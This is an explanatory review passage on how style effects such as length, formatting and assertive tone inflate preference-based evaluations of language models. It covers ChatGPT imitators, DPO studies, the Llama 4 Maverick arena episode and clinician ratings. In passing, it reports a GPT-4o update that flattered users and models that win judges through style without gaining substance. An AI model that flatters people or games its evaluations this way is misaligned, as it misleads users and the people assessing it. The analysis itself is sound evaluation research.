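*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline model with two models trained on curated examples, one of which also went through DPO. The two trained models averaged 339 and 335 words per answer, so length can't explain much of the difference between them. The baseline wrote shorter answers, and length may have helped both trained models beat it. But many of the baseline's failures were answers that gave too little context or avoided the moral question, so the training was partly meant to produce longer answers. The three assessors had also led the teams that curated the training data, which is a separate reason for caution.

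A style bias that cancels out when two models are compared with each other can still affect the result when either is compared with a model that writes plainly. Even when two models have the same average style, the comparison can be biased if the judge favors answers from its own model family.

Presentation effects are least likely to cancel out in the comparison developers care about most, between a model before and after preference training. That training can make models use more formatting, and early evidence suggests that it also makes them sound more assertive. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that length accounts for much of the measured gain from such training.

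Another approach is to reverse the difference in style and ask people to judge again. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried this with length. In its original comparisons, the answer designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. Returning annotators then judged versions in which the length difference ran the other way. The analysis assumes that

win rate before = 50% + Q + L, and win rate after = 50% + Q − L,

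where L is the part that goes with length and Q is the rest. If the rate had fallen from 67% to 55%, for instance, L would be 6 points and Q would be 11. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that L is not purely bias. Shortening a good answer may remove something useful, and people who then like it less are judging its content.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators, the largest with 13 billion parameters, mostly on conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the imitators'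 answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Benchmarks gave a very different picture. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

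The general imitators didn't improve on the tests of coding and broad knowledge either. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time missed errors in confident, well-organized answers. This is plausible and fits the later experiment on assertive wording. But the study doesn't measure how many votes were due to style, because the researchers never varied style while keeping content fixed. The 70% figure also counts ties, so it isn't a win rate. The raters did notice some differences in ability. Their ratings leveled off as the imitation data grew but rose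 with the size of the base model, which also improved benchmark scores.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute drops like the one on Natural Questions to a mismatch between conversational training and the format of the benchmarks, so the models may not have forgotten facts. It is more certain that the models did not improve.

Some of the gains were real. The base models often failed to stay on task, while the imitation models followed instructions and produced less toxic text, having learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. A developer could fairly have reported that imitation made a model more pleasant and easier to use, but the claim that imitation models nearly matched ChatGPT failed.

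### Preference training and direct tests

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score higher with a model judge also do better on the qualities developers usually claim to improve. They took the judge's scores from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. To measure the qualities directly, they combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, containing more than 152,000 items on knowledge, instruction following and safety.

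They applied DPO to three models based on Llama 3 8B, each already fine-tuned on example answers, and measured the effect. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The Magpie model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, a gain of about 199 Elo points. But its knowledge score fell by more than the margin of error, as did those of the other two models. The changes in instruction following were all too small to distinguish from chance.

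Safety is a partial exception. Of the three models compared here, the one with by far the largest preference gain also had the largest safety gain, although Feuer and colleagues state that judge preferences don't correlate with safety. Three models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out.

#### What the judge rewarded

Feuer and colleagues had each judge rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as give an overall verdict, to see what drove the scores. Across four judges, the models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The style correlation is hard to interpret because a judge that forms a general impression of an answer may give it high marks for everything, including style.

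Their experiment with altered answers is more informative. They changed one feature of every answer from the DPO-trained Magpie model and recalculated its score, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm far more than a factual error. However, the rewriting prompt specified an obnoxious and irritating tone, which most users would also reject. Extreme compression can remove explanation as well as padding. GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the errors. Stronger judges seldom preferred a wrong math solution because of its formatting, so the 13% figure may not apply to them.

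#### Objections to the direct measures

The direct measures are also open to objections, some of which Feuer and colleagues raise. They count a model as more honest if it scores higher on knowledge, but concede that honesty involves more than that. A model that knows less but admits what it doesn't know could well be more honest. Their results for preference training come from 8-billion-parameter models and a single preference dataset, and Feuer and colleagues note earlier research in which only small models lost knowledge. Some alternatives to DPO did better, although none improved on the starting model in every respect.

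Their comparison of eight leading models is also less conclusive than it looks. Preference rankings correlated at 0.40 to 0.68 with two direct benchmarks, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a correlation below about 0.71 is compatible with no relationship, but also with a strong one.

#### Later tests of preference gains

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a similar split when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

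LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that Arena-Hard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the arena itself. The experiment also can't show that style caused the gain, because the model may have learned to handle the kinds of questions that arena users ask.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about style. They kept two Gemma 2 models fixed and used a standard preference dataset to train a small add-on that adjusts interpretable features inside them. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much of the improvement on the training objective disappeared. Switching off the changes to style features, such as those for markdown and lists, removed 58% of the improvement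 in the smaller model and 21% in the larger. For features related to honesty, safety and ethics, the figures were 1% and 6%.

So the easiest way for the add-on to fit this preference data was largely through style. Ordinary preference training may work differently, since it left the larger model's accuracy on grade-school math at 78%, while the add-on reduced it from 76% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues also sorted the features with automatic labels, which agreed only moderately well with human labels.

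### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and promoted its high rank on Chatbot Arena. An "experimental" version held that rank, second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version fell to fifth with style control on, and that the downloadable version entered the rankings at 32nd.

Meta had disclosed that the arena version was experimental and, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, arena rules didn't specifically forbid customized models. But many users assumed it was the public model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, they soon noticed that the public model lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, which showed long and heavily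 formatted answers. The site said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely agreed with that description. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, he said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version to reach the top of the arena and that the released model had no such tuning. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit," with different models used for different benchmarks.

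The incident shows that a developer can make a version of a model that wins many more arena votes than the version it releases. The ranks don't show how much of the difference came from style, because the two versions were different models and the tuning may have changed other things too. Many scores in that part of the leaderboard were close together, so a gap of thirty places may make the difference look larger than it was.

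The fall from second to fifth doesn't isolate the effect of style either. Style control at the time didn't adjust for emotional tone. The regression also lowers the rating of any model that formats heavily, whether its formatting misleads voters or helps them. In the French data, the correlation between a model's average formatting and its change in rating after adjustment was −0.98. To estimate the share due to style, an evaluator would need raw and adjusted scores for both versions of Maverick, or votes on the experimental version's answers rewritten in the public version's plain style.

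Private testing may have contributed too. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the arena leading up to the release. A developer that tests many equally good versions and publishes the best score benefits from luck. LMArena calculates that this advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. The calculation excludes the lasting advantage a developer can gain by using the tests to learn which style voters like.

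### When users want the style

There is a good case for leaving some presentation effects in the score. Headings benefit people if they make an answer easier to use, and the meta-analysis that Zilinskas and colleagues cite also found that visual cues reduced the mental effort people reported. Someone who asks for advice after a bad day at work may want a warm reply as much as a correct one. An adjustment that removes these benefits understates how much better the new model serves these people.

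Votes for style can also reflect preferences that people can state. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who had asked for longer or shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, tended to weight length accordingly when they chose between answers. The study also compared the qualities people said they valued with the qualities they rewarded. The researchers found almost no match on average when they estimated those qualities from features of the text, but a positive match when they used other participants' impressions of the answers. Some apparent evidence that people say they want substance but reward style may therefore come from poor measures of substance.

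*Preference learning made easy* (2025) goes further and argues that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter when the only data available are preferences. This is a reasonable defense of reporting win rates, but it also limits what a developer can conclude from them. If the new model's entire lead in the 57% example came from warmth, it would still be true that people prefer the model, but the result would not support a claim that it is more honest. Preference and honesty can even move in opposite directions, as with the GPT-4o update that did well with users in testing but turned out to flatter them.

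#### Clinicians' choices and safety ratings

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, one of the larger tests of how often preference and safety conflict, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time. But they rated the two answers equally accurate in another 37% of comparisons and equally harmless in another 42%, so differences in that quality can't have decided those votes.

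Elhassan and colleagues then predicted the choices from two groups of features. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and a group they call "surface" features scored 0.59. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily, much as bold and length do. The surface group also includes clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which are hard to dismiss as surface features in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out an important warning.

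The resulting preference ranking was still a poor guide to safety. Clinicians rated 18.0% of the top-ranked model's answers as harmful to some degree, compared with 7.2% of the second-ranked model's, although the models weren't all tested on the same cases.

Elhassan and colleagues changed individual votes instead of subtracting the effect of style. They reversed a vote whenever the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model, which changed the order of the models. A vote for the clearer answer stood unless the same clinician had rated that answer less accurate or more harmful. The method depends on clinicians noticing errors, and those who miss a confidently stated error when voting may also miss it when rating.
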